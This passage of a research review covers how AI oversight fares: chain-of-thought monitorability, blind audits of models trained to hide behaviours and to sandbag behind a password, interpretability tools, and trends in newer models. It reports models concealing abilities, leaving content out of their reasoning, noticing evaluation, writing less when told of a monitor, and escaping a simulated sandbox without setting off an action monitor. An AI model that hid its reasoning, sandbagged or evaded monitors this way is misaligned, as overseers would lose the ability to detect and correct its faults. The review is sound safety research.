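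An overseer with access to the model's activations may be able to look for an influence that the text omits. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that monitorability depends more on the task's structure and on access to activations than on whether the model writes out its reasoning.

### Evidence of faithfulness and evidence of monitorability

A test of whether reasoning is faithful doesn't show whether a monitor can use it, or the reverse. If the model that followed the leaked key writes that it ignored the key, its account is unfaithful, but a monitor that flags every mention of leaked material would still raise the right alarm. If the late-fee agent writes "key the table on the fixture IDs", its account may be faithful, but a novice would see nothing wrong.

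Li and colleagues looked for this separation in two experiments. In the security experiment, they found a direction in the model's activations associated with reasoning about whether code contained a vulnerability. Removing the information along that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing a random direction changed it in 5 to 11. Removing the vulnerability direction also eliminated the relevant reasoning from 13 of the 27 texts that had contained it.

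This is modest evidence that the written step was connected to the model's computation. The difference in verdicts fell just short of the usual 0.05 significance threshold (p = 0.051), and the evidence for the change in the text was only slightly stronger (p = 0.034). The AI jury still graded the same model's analyses badly, whatever these results imply about faithfulness.

In the other experiment, a monitor succeeded even though there was no evidence that the model's reasoning was faithful. The model answered factual questions with and without a hint from an authority, and the monitor correctly identified which answers had changed. The researchers then tried seven ways of finding a compact mechanism inside the model that produced the change, and none worked. Such a mechanism may still exist, but the monitor's success doesn't show whether it does or whether the reasoning was faithful.

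The test doesn't even show that the reasoning helped, because it used a small set of cases and a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well. Yeadon's answer-matching program shows the same weakness in a much larger test. To show that a monitor understands an explanation, researchers have to compare that monitor with one that can't see the explanation, and include cases where the output alone doesn't reveal the fault.

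Li and colleagues propose that researchers state which property they are claiming, what material they examined, and which steps of their argument they tested and which they only assumed. Under that standard, Young's counts would support a claim that these models usually mention conspicuous hints in their reasoning. Showing that a particular monitor can detect the hints' influence would require a separate test of that monitor, including cases where the model read the hint and rejected it.

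## Blind tests in which investigators look for hidden or unexplained behaviour

Researchers use blind tests to measure how much interpretability tools help an overseer find what a model's reasoning leaves out. One group trains a hidden behaviour into a model. An investigator, either a person or an AI agent, gets the model, a set of tools and limited time, but no description of the behaviour. The group then compares the investigator's conclusion with the behaviour it trained. Researchers run the test with and without a tool, and the difference in results is the tool's uplift.

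Finding an unknown fault is harder than monitoring for a known one. Suppose a developer trained the late-fee agent to hard-code test answers, then asked an investigator what was wrong with it. A monitor told to look for test-gaming only has to judge each patch, but the investigator might spend the whole time asking about politics or medicine and never give the agent a programming problem.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its reward. Most of the newer tests use AI agents because they can repeat a test as often as researchers like, whereas people can attempt it only once before they know the answer.

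### Three tools for reading activations

A model's activations at each word or part of a word are a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that breaks the list down into a small number of active "features", chosen from a very large set. Each feature tends to be active on similar pieces of text, and another AI system reads those pieces and writes a label for the feature, such as "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". The investigator gets many labels at every position and has to decide which are unusual, then work out what behaviour could explain them.

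An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The investigator picks a stretch of text and asks, for example, what the other model is trying to achieve. The oracle answers in ordinary sentences, but how useful the answer is depends on the question, and the investigator can't easily tell a correct answer from a plausible guess.

A **natural-language autoencoder** describes a model's activations without the investigator having to ask a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The reward is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. This encourages informative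 descriptions but doesn't guarantee that every statement in them is true. The investigator still has to read descriptions from many positions and decide which ones matter.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says of earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, that "they don't speak for themselves". Descriptions in plain English are certainly more legible than lists of features, but they don't necessarily tell an investigator more about why a model did something.

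### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and hard-coding test cases, as the late-fee agent did. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. They trained half using only examples of good concealment, and for the rest they also penalised confessions.

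The investigator was always Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times in each configuration. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to chat | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Simple prompting tools, used by hand | 34.5% to 35.0% |
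| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

All three automated tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in text completion it continues raw text outside the chat format. These methods added nothing to ordinary chat when investigators used them by hand. In the automated versions, an auxiliary model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the tool returned all the results.

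The auxiliary model was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the gain of about 20 points came from the routine rather than from a more capable model. The routine made an average investigator use a method thoroughly and also gave it many more samples to look at. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

Five of the tools were white-box, meaning they read or alter a model's internals. These were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens (which translates activations into likely next words), and two kinds of steering, which add a chosen pattern to the activations to shift the model's answers in some direction. How much these tools helped depended on how the model had been trained.

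| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Examples | Little change, at about 34% |
| Documents | Examples and penalties | 3.5 points worse than chat alone |
| Demonstrations | Examples and penalties | 3.8 points worse than chat alone |

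Across the four kinds of model, these effects almost exactly cancel. Honesty steering accounted for much of the negative effect, doing 13 points worse than chat alone. The reported figures imply that the other four white-box tools averaged about 3 points better than chat, a small gain given that white-box tools have access to everything inside the model.

The averages hide some large individual effects. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In the version of the model trained on documents and on examples of concealment, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The tool showed active features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. These labels gave the investigator a subject to ask about but did not identify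 the bias, which emerged when it asked the model about AI policy.

With 56 models and 12 tools, there are 672 such comparisons, and several gaps as wide as 1 against 8 would appear by chance. This gap is probably real, because the features were obviously connected to the questions that followed. But even here, other tools did better than the sparse autoencoder. Activation oracles led to success in 14 runs, and automated prefilling and text completion in 15 each.

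### From a tool's output to the right conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, by having a classifier judge whether the tools' outputs pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test gave the investigating agent little help. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

**Investigators leave tools unused or use them badly.** In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had a manual text-completion tool, it never used the tool. For the document-trained behaviours that the automated version reliably brought out, the agent with the manual tool succeeded only about 15% of the time. When the agent used prefilling, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway.

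**Irrelevant evidence distracts the agents.** Petri's summaries came mostly from high-stakes sabotage scenarios. Agents that read them asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and half of those agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped agents catch a model that agrees with users who are wrong, raising successes from 17 of 64 runs to 41. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 runs to 37. Honesty steering was worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

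**The agents fail to form the right hypothesis.** For the model that hard-codes test cases, the sparse autoencoder returned a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". An engineer who had seen agents game tests might have connected this to hard-coding at once, but the agent instead asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model growing more enthusiastic as the conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

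In terms of the c × s illustration, the tools raised the chance that a clue was present, but the gain was small because the investigator was unlikely to recognise it. Automated prompting fixes the first cause but helps much less with the third. A better-informed investigator would presumably fix the third but help much less with the first.

The success rates measure only sensitivity, because every model had a hidden behaviour and investigators could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Investigators also got no credit for finding a genuine fault that nobody had planted, and there was at least one. A mistake in the data taught some early versions of the models to continue past their own reply and invent the user's next message. A later check found this in about 20% of sampled transcripts. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments.

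Blind tests can produce false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read answers from models with and without a planted quirk. When the prompt forbade a model to deny having goals, the auditor rarely concluded that a quirk-free model had no quirk. Instead, it usually named a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model.

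### Five models and a human team

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested human investigators and counted their false alarms. A team of three or four people tried to find out which of five models were sandbagging, or concealing abilities during tests. Another team had built the models to make this difficult. Two of them performed like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were not sandbagging, but two of those had odd habits meant to attract suspicion.

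The investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models. The last two columns show how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After 160 hours | After 240 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
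| Oak | Sandbagged on one kind of task | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless, a padded copy of a small Llama model | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Their percentages probably overstate their confidence, because the rules required them to put at least 90% on a sandbagging model to win. After the first phase, they wrongly cleared one model, Cedar, for deployment. They were suspicious of Yew partly because it was weaker than they expected, although it was functionally identical to the reference model they had been using as an example of a safe model.

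The probes had pointed to Cedar, whose deception scores were high across many tasks and rose more consistently than any other model's. The team didn't rely on these scores because the probes also reacted to harmless things, such as Baobab's double negatives, and might not have learned to detect deception at all. That caution was sometimes right. When the team asked Oak to underperform on purpose, its probe scores didn't rise as they should have, so the team discarded those scores, and later analysis supported the decision.

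The evidence was present and the investigators had plenty of technical knowledge, but they lacked a way to tell a trustworthy score from a spurious one. Taylor and colleagues think that looking more closely at which words triggered the probes would have made the team more confident, though it probably would not have amounted to proof.

Training worked better. The team trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score jumped, which would suggest that it already had the ability. Cedar's scores jumped on several tasks. Oak went undetected because the team ran out of time before trying this on the one kind of task where Oak sandbagged; a later attempt raised its score by about 35 points. Training also raised some harmless models' scores, which is why the team still suspected Baobab.

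The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after they knew the answers. Both sandbagging models showed features related to errors, hedging and refusal. But the most active feature in the original, harmless Llama model during the tests was about refusing an unethical request, which an investigator might easily have mistaken for a sign of sandbagging. The researchers remain divided on whether the tool would have helped. The experiment involved only five models and one team, too few to give reliable error rates for any of the methods.

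### Behaviour that nobody planted

Real models develop odd behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to find such cases and test their causes. It samples a model's responses to prompts, mostly from real conversations, and flags unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt, samples new responses after each edit, and records how often the behaviour still occurs.

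In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The model said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The names of the two inputs had misled the model, which made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction task. Another AI model, the predictor, reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit will substantially change the behaviour. It can also call one of the three activation-reading tools up to five times. The AUROC scores below cover 1,294 claims about Gemma, and guessing would give a score of 0.5.

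| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse at predicting. The researchers got the same result with a second, smaller target model and with a target that reasons before answering. Allowing more calls or showing more positions made no difference. They also left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve each tool's prompts and settings, but the tools still did not help.

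The tools' outputs usually described both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but not the causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. The descriptions that the predictor requested from the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link for only 3 of these claims (0.6%). Searching every position in the text raised this to 1.2%.

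Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so they carried some information. But the predictor could already get almost all of it from the conversation, and adding the hints to its prediction improved AUROC by 0.001.

The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions made Opus more reluctant to say that an edit would matter, and no better at telling which edits would. With them, Opus correctly identified 63% of the edits that mattered, down from 73%, and 81% of those that didn't, up from 74%. By the usual signal-detection formulas, d′, which measures how well Opus told the two kinds of edit apart, went from about 1.26 to 1.21. The criterion, which measures its reluctance to say that an edit would matter, rose from about 0.02 to 0.27.

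In one example, readable descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, and Gemma looked up the channel of "xqc", a famous streamer the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as a default setting for an unrelated tool. The predictor at first leaned slightly towards this explanation. Then it read descriptions about generating examples of famous streamers and wrongly decided that changing the default would make no difference.

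### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict less than the headlines suggest. White-box tools helped little in auditing the average AuditBench model, and Karvonen and colleagues found that they did not help in investigating natural behaviour. Still, some of the successes with planted behaviour are too large to dismiss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents equipped with a natural-language autoencoder beat the baselines when auditing a deliberately misaligned model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites the CHIVE result as evidence that tools such as activation oracles do not clearly help investigating agents. That conclusion is too broad, because an activation oracle helped Haiku find the bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs.

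The best-supported explanation is that planting a behaviour can leave unusually readable traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on random web text, averaged the difference in activations over the first five token positions, and translated that difference into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, one of the top words was "Culinary", although the web text had nothing to do with food.

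An agent with this information identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without it did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data, and ordinary chat training left few or none.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, went further by ensuring that the models they compared showed a planted behaviour about equally often. An investigator using activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating such a model. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers worked the behaviour into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect,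 contrary to the earlier result.

These were small models with harmless quirks, such as a fondness for Italian food. But the strength of the behaviour stayed roughly constant, so the differences must come largely from how it got into the model. In AuditBench, too, the white-box tools helped on average with only one of the four kinds of training. A developer who tested a tool on one easy kind of model could badly overestimate what it would reveal in a real one. This problem is separate from whether interpretability can ever give high assurance.

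Karvonen and colleagues add that planted and natural behaviours call for different kinds of evidence. If a model has a secret word, an investigator can look for suspicious concepts that are active in the model but absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min", so an investigator would expect to find it among the active concepts anyway. The investigator needs to know what the concept did, which a list of active concepts doesn't show.

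Access also differed. The AuditBench agent could follow up a vague hint by asking the model questions, which is how it solved the regulation case. CHIVE's predictors could only read, because changing the prompt would have meant running the experiment they were supposed to predict. This probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it. The investigators in the *Lottery* experiment also worked only from what the activation oracles returned, and they often succeeded when the behaviour had been trained in directly, though they had the advantage that the oracles could compare each model with its version from before the training.

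Another difference is that in AuditBench the investigator had to discover what was wrong, while in CHIVE the predictor was told the behaviour and a possible cause and only had to judge whether the two were connected. Guessing a cause is often easy once the behaviour is known. Karvonen and colleagues described four puzzling behaviours to two older Claude models, leaving out the explanations that a natural-language autoencoder had helped to find. For each behaviour, the models named the published cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. A tool that suggests where to look is therefore much more useful to someone who has no idea what the fault is.

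None of these experiments gave the same investigator both planted and natural behaviours on the same task, so we can't fully separate the explanations. Readable traces and the nature of the evidence seem to matter most, and read-only access seems to matter less.

### Whether better investigators gain more

AuditBench's main results come from one investigator, so they can't show how uplift changes with the investigator's skill. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that careful packaging of a tool may matter less as agents become more capable. If so, a better investigator would gain more from a raw tool, which would make skill and the tool complements. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

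The few tests that vary the investigator tend to suggest that the investigator's skill matters little. In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well overall, while a weaker model gained more from the activation differences than GPT-5 did. This is what one would expect if the traces in those differences are so obvious that reading them takes little skill.

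A side experiment in the CHIVE paper tested a wider range of readers. The researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other models, from the small Gemma-3-12B up to Opus 4.8, and asked them to predict the effect of edits. The explanations helped the weakest readers, apparently by making up for skill they lacked, but made the strongest readers' predictions worse. The strong readers had been predicting well from the conversation alone, and the explanations, which were confident and specific but often wrong, seem to have interfered with that skill. The entrance-exam students' results with full reasoning hinted at the same pattern.

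Skill at a task may also differ from skill with a tool. The three predictors in the CHIVE experiment were almost equally good at reading the conversation. When they used the natural-language autoencoder, the scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 barely fell, while Gemini's fell by 0.139. A developer choosing among them by their unaided scores could not have foreseen this difference.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) uses two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, to study how the background information an auditor receives affects what it elicits from a model. The analysis allows this effect to vary across auditor-model pairs. But the researchers chose GPT-5.6 Sol for its ability and Grok 4.5 because it has fewer guardrails, so a difference between their results could reflect willingness as much as skill.

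A cleaner test would be fairly easy to run. The 56 AuditBench models, the investigating agent and the tools are all public, so someone could repeat the 13 configurations with a weaker and a stronger investigator in place of Haiku 4.5. Adding some models with no hidden behaviour would also be worthwhile.

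## Observations over time: successive models and oversight in daily use

The evidence a model leaves and the skill of the people who read it can both change over time. Most of the experiments so far tested one set of models and one group of overseers at a single point in time. Repeated measurements show fairly clearly that newer models can leave less for an overseer to read. The effect of regular AI use on overseers' skill is much less certain.

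### Solving problems without written reasoning

Since May 2026, UK AISI has used its pre-release tests of models to track several properties that help overseers. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

One of them is how much a model needs to write to solve a problem. The researchers gave models maths problems and had them answer without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition-level student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, and the models may have answered in seconds.

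A separate estimate is broadly consistent with this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks, including puzzles and questions that require looking up one fact to find the next. It estimated that the tasks Astra completes half the time without a chain of thought would take a human probably 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly as little as 8 minutes or as much as an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

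Korbak and colleagues argue that a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text. This may still be true, but the number of steps required now seems much larger than it was a year ago.

The change matters most for misbehaviour that takes a lot of planning. The late-fee agent needed little planning. A programmer can copy five expected amounts into a table in a minute or two, so even an earlier model could probably have decided to do it without writing anything down. If such a model wrote "let me just make the test pass", it did so because models tend to think out loud even when they don't need the text. However, minutes of competition maths may not correspond to minutes of planning, and a model's ability to solve a maths problem silently doesn't show that it would hide a plan.

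Some models can also do useful computation while producing text that carries no information about the problem. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 frontier models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code. When they put the same irrelevant text before every answer, accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points. With such text, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on its main task.

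These tasks were artificial, and Baherwani and colleagues don't claim that a model could use the effect to hide real misbehaviour from a monitor. Some of the gain may not come from extra computation on the question. In one multiplication test with an open-weight model, the gain persisted when the researchers prevented the irrelevant text from drawing on anything before it, including the question. But in another test, a probe could partly predict the right answer from the model's activations during the irrelevant text. An overseer with access to the activations might therefore detect computation that the text doesn't show.

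### Leaving things out on request

A model that writes out its reasoning may still be able to control what goes into it. When UK AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute gives no figures for how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

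Models have quickly become better at following instructions about their own reasoning text. In March 2026, OpenAI found that frontier models were surprisingly bad at this and described the result as good news for monitoring. By September, according to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's controllability score had risen from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

A higher controllability score doesn't always mean a model is harder to monitor. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) compared three kinds of instruction about a model's reasoning: leaving something out, such as a particular word; adding something, such as a number before each sentence; and changing the style, such as writing in Spanish. Across 12 models, those better at adding and restyling tended to be slightly worse at leaving things out (average correlation −0.29). Models better at leaving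 things out were sometimes less monitorable, while those better at adding and restyling were mostly more monitorable.

A combined score could therefore rise because a model has learned to number its sentences, which would barely help it hide a plan. UK AISI's result is more directly worrying because it concerns omission.

The same experiments suggest why earlier models scored so badly. Qwen3-32B began nearly all its reasoning with the same word, whatever the instructions. When the researchers blocked its usual openings, its average compliance rose from about 8% to 25%, and adding an example of compliant reasoning raised it to 49%. So part of its apparent inability to control the text was a habit of starting the same way. The gains were mainly in adding and restyling text, so the experiments don't show that omission is equally easy to improve.

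OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, its report on the model's safety tests, acknowledges that models of this class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text on another subject, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

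Models may also write differently when they infer that they are being observed. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote markedly less reasoning when told about a monitor.

That last result complicates the c × s illustration, which treats the presence of a clue and the overseer's ability to recognise it as separate quantities. If announcing a monitor makes an agent write less, adding an overseer can reduce the number of clues. A developer who tested a monitor on old transcripts from agents that didn't know about it could overestimate how well it would work in use. However, shorter reasoning may still include the important parts, and we can't tell from a word count whether it does.

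### Which parts of development affect monitorability

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI studied how several stages of a model's development contribute to these trends. They measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how well it controls the text of its chain of thought when it writes one.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers measure progress by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Wang, Low and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing out their reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability.

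Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase the model's control over its reasoning text, and so can training on text written by other models. OpenAI had reported in March that this control falls quickly with more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Both findings may hold if the effect depends on what the training rewards, but they make it risky to assume that further training will keep reasoning text honest.

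If the link with perplexity is causal, developers can't easily avoid the first problem, because lower perplexity is one of the main aims of pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are reliably better at working without written reasoning. The post argues that all frontier developers should publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then see whether a new model follows the existing trend or is harder to monitor for some additional reason.

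Another possible reason is a change in architecture. An ordinary transformer passes information through its layers once for each token it writes. A looped transformer passes it through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before writing each one. For example, a model with 48 layers and 4 loops has an effective depth of 192 layers. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses a looped design.

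In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested whether more loops make a model harder to monitor. They used Ouro, a family of small open-weight models that can run with different numbers of loops without retraining. On five of their eight tasks, they gave the model the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. A monitor then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged and relied on that guess.

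Their score allows for the model sometimes being right without the guess. If it answers correctly 80% of the time with the guess and 60% without it, at least a quarter of its successes depend on the guess. A monitor that finds the guess acknowledged in 20% of successes then scores 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. The score is capped at 100% and doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%.

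The clearest falls came when the researchers told the model to conceal what had influenced its answer. These are the results for the smaller Ouro model, with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Task | Monitorability score with 4 loops | Monitorability score with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The scores on the other five tasks stayed relatively stable. The drops in monitorability don't seem to come from the model getting worse at the tasks, because changes in its success rate were almost unrelated to changes in monitorability. Some examples suggest that with more loops, the model treated the user's guess as a check on its own answer or didn't mention it.

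Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that looped models are systematically harder to monitor. The models also differed in their training, which could have hidden a real difference. Together, the two comparisons suggest that extra loops can make a given model harder to monitor on some tasks, but that factors other than architecture also matter. They don't establish why Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors, since it is also far more capable than they are.

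The decline may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output, much like the information reward tested on small Qwen models. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through training to shorten it, training against a monitor, or training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three, and the method needed neither correct labels nor a monitor.

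This differs from the usual problem with Astra. The three models had lost monitorability through a known process, but a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may have little need for the text that training tries to make informative.

### What people outside the developer can read

Outside overseers often see less of a model's reasoning than its developer does. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews several companies' documentation on access to reasoning. OpenAI gives customers summaries and the number of reasoning tokens, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic offers different display settings, including a summary, and some of its most capable models omit the reasoning by default. Google displays a thinking process in one of its developer tools.

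For an overseer at a hospital or a bank, a change in these settings can matter more than a change in the model. If the late-fee agent wrote a complete account of its lookup table but the bank received only "updated the fee calculation", the bank's coverage would be close to zero. A default that omits the reasoning removes important clues that even a short summary could have preserved.

The developer can still read the original, and may be the only organisation that can. An outside auditor checking a developer's claim about monitorability therefore needs either special access or an independent way to produce the same evidence.

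Developers also have commercial reasons to reduce visible reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues point out that shorter outputs cost less to serve, and that competitors can't easily copy a model's reasoning if it never appears in the text. They expect future developers to train explicitly for hidden computation. If they are right, the loss of evidence would come from deliberate choices as well as general progress.

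### Whether better monitors have made up for the loss

Monitors improve too, and a newer one might detect subtler clues or learn more from an agent's actions alone. Monitors differed widely in the physics experiment, which suggests that they have had plenty of room to improve.

UK AISI tested a monitor that read only the actions of models trying to get out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what an agent can reach. Because this monitor didn't read the chain of thought, the test says more about detection from actions than about the value of reasoning text. These are the results in the most weakly protected sandbox:

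| Model | Attempts that got out without an alarm |
|---|---|
| Earlier models | Below 15% |
| A newer model, code-named DERWENT | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 45% |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. When getting out required the most complicated actions, the monitor caught nearly every attempt.

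These figures depend on both how often a model escapes and how often the monitor misses an escape. Suppose an earlier model escapes in 30% of its attempts and a newer one in 90%, and the monitor misses half of each model's escapes. Undetected escapes would rise from 15% to 45% of attempts, even though the monitor was just as good at noticing escapes as before. To show that escapes have become harder to notice, a researcher would need to report the share of successful escapes that the monitor missed.

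OpenAI's measurements are more direct evidence of a loss of monitorability. Its system card, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability for Astra. A monitor that saw the full context also did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, which suggests that seeing the rest of the record didn't make up for what was missing from the reasoning. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models.

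Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers who had argued for monitoring chains of thought, was on OpenAI's technical staff when Astra came out. He wrote that such monitoring "has no good substitute now". UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also treats its weakening as a problem for oversight as a whole.

The c × s illustration shows why a better monitor may not be enough. Suppose an older model leaves a usable clue to 90% of its faults and the monitor recognises 60% of those clues, so it detects 54% of the faults. If a newer model leaves a usable clue to only half of its faults, even a monitor that recognises every clue will catch only 50%. Once fewer than 54% of faults leave a usable clue, only a different source of evidence can restore the old detection rate.

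It is still unknown whether developers have reached that point. A direct test would use an old and a new monitor on both an old and a new model, with comparable tasks and faults. If the old monitor scored 0.80 on the old model and the new monitor scored the same on the new one, better monitoring would have made up for the loss. The figures UK AISI and OpenAI have published compare generations of models but don't separate the monitor's progress in this way.

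A developer could also accept a weaker monitor if the model misbehaved less often. If a model commits 10 faults in 10,000 tasks and the monitor misses a fifth of them, two get through. Two also get through if the model commits 4 faults and the monitor misses half. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra broke security and safety rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a developer has to detect faults to know how many there are, so the less monitorable a model is, the harder it is to be sure that it misbehaves less.

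### Whether regular AI use erodes an overseer's skill

People's skill at a task may decline when they have AI help every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel called adenomas, which can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four centres in Poland that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI tool to point out possible growths.

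After the tool arrived, doctors at these centres used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations without AI | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
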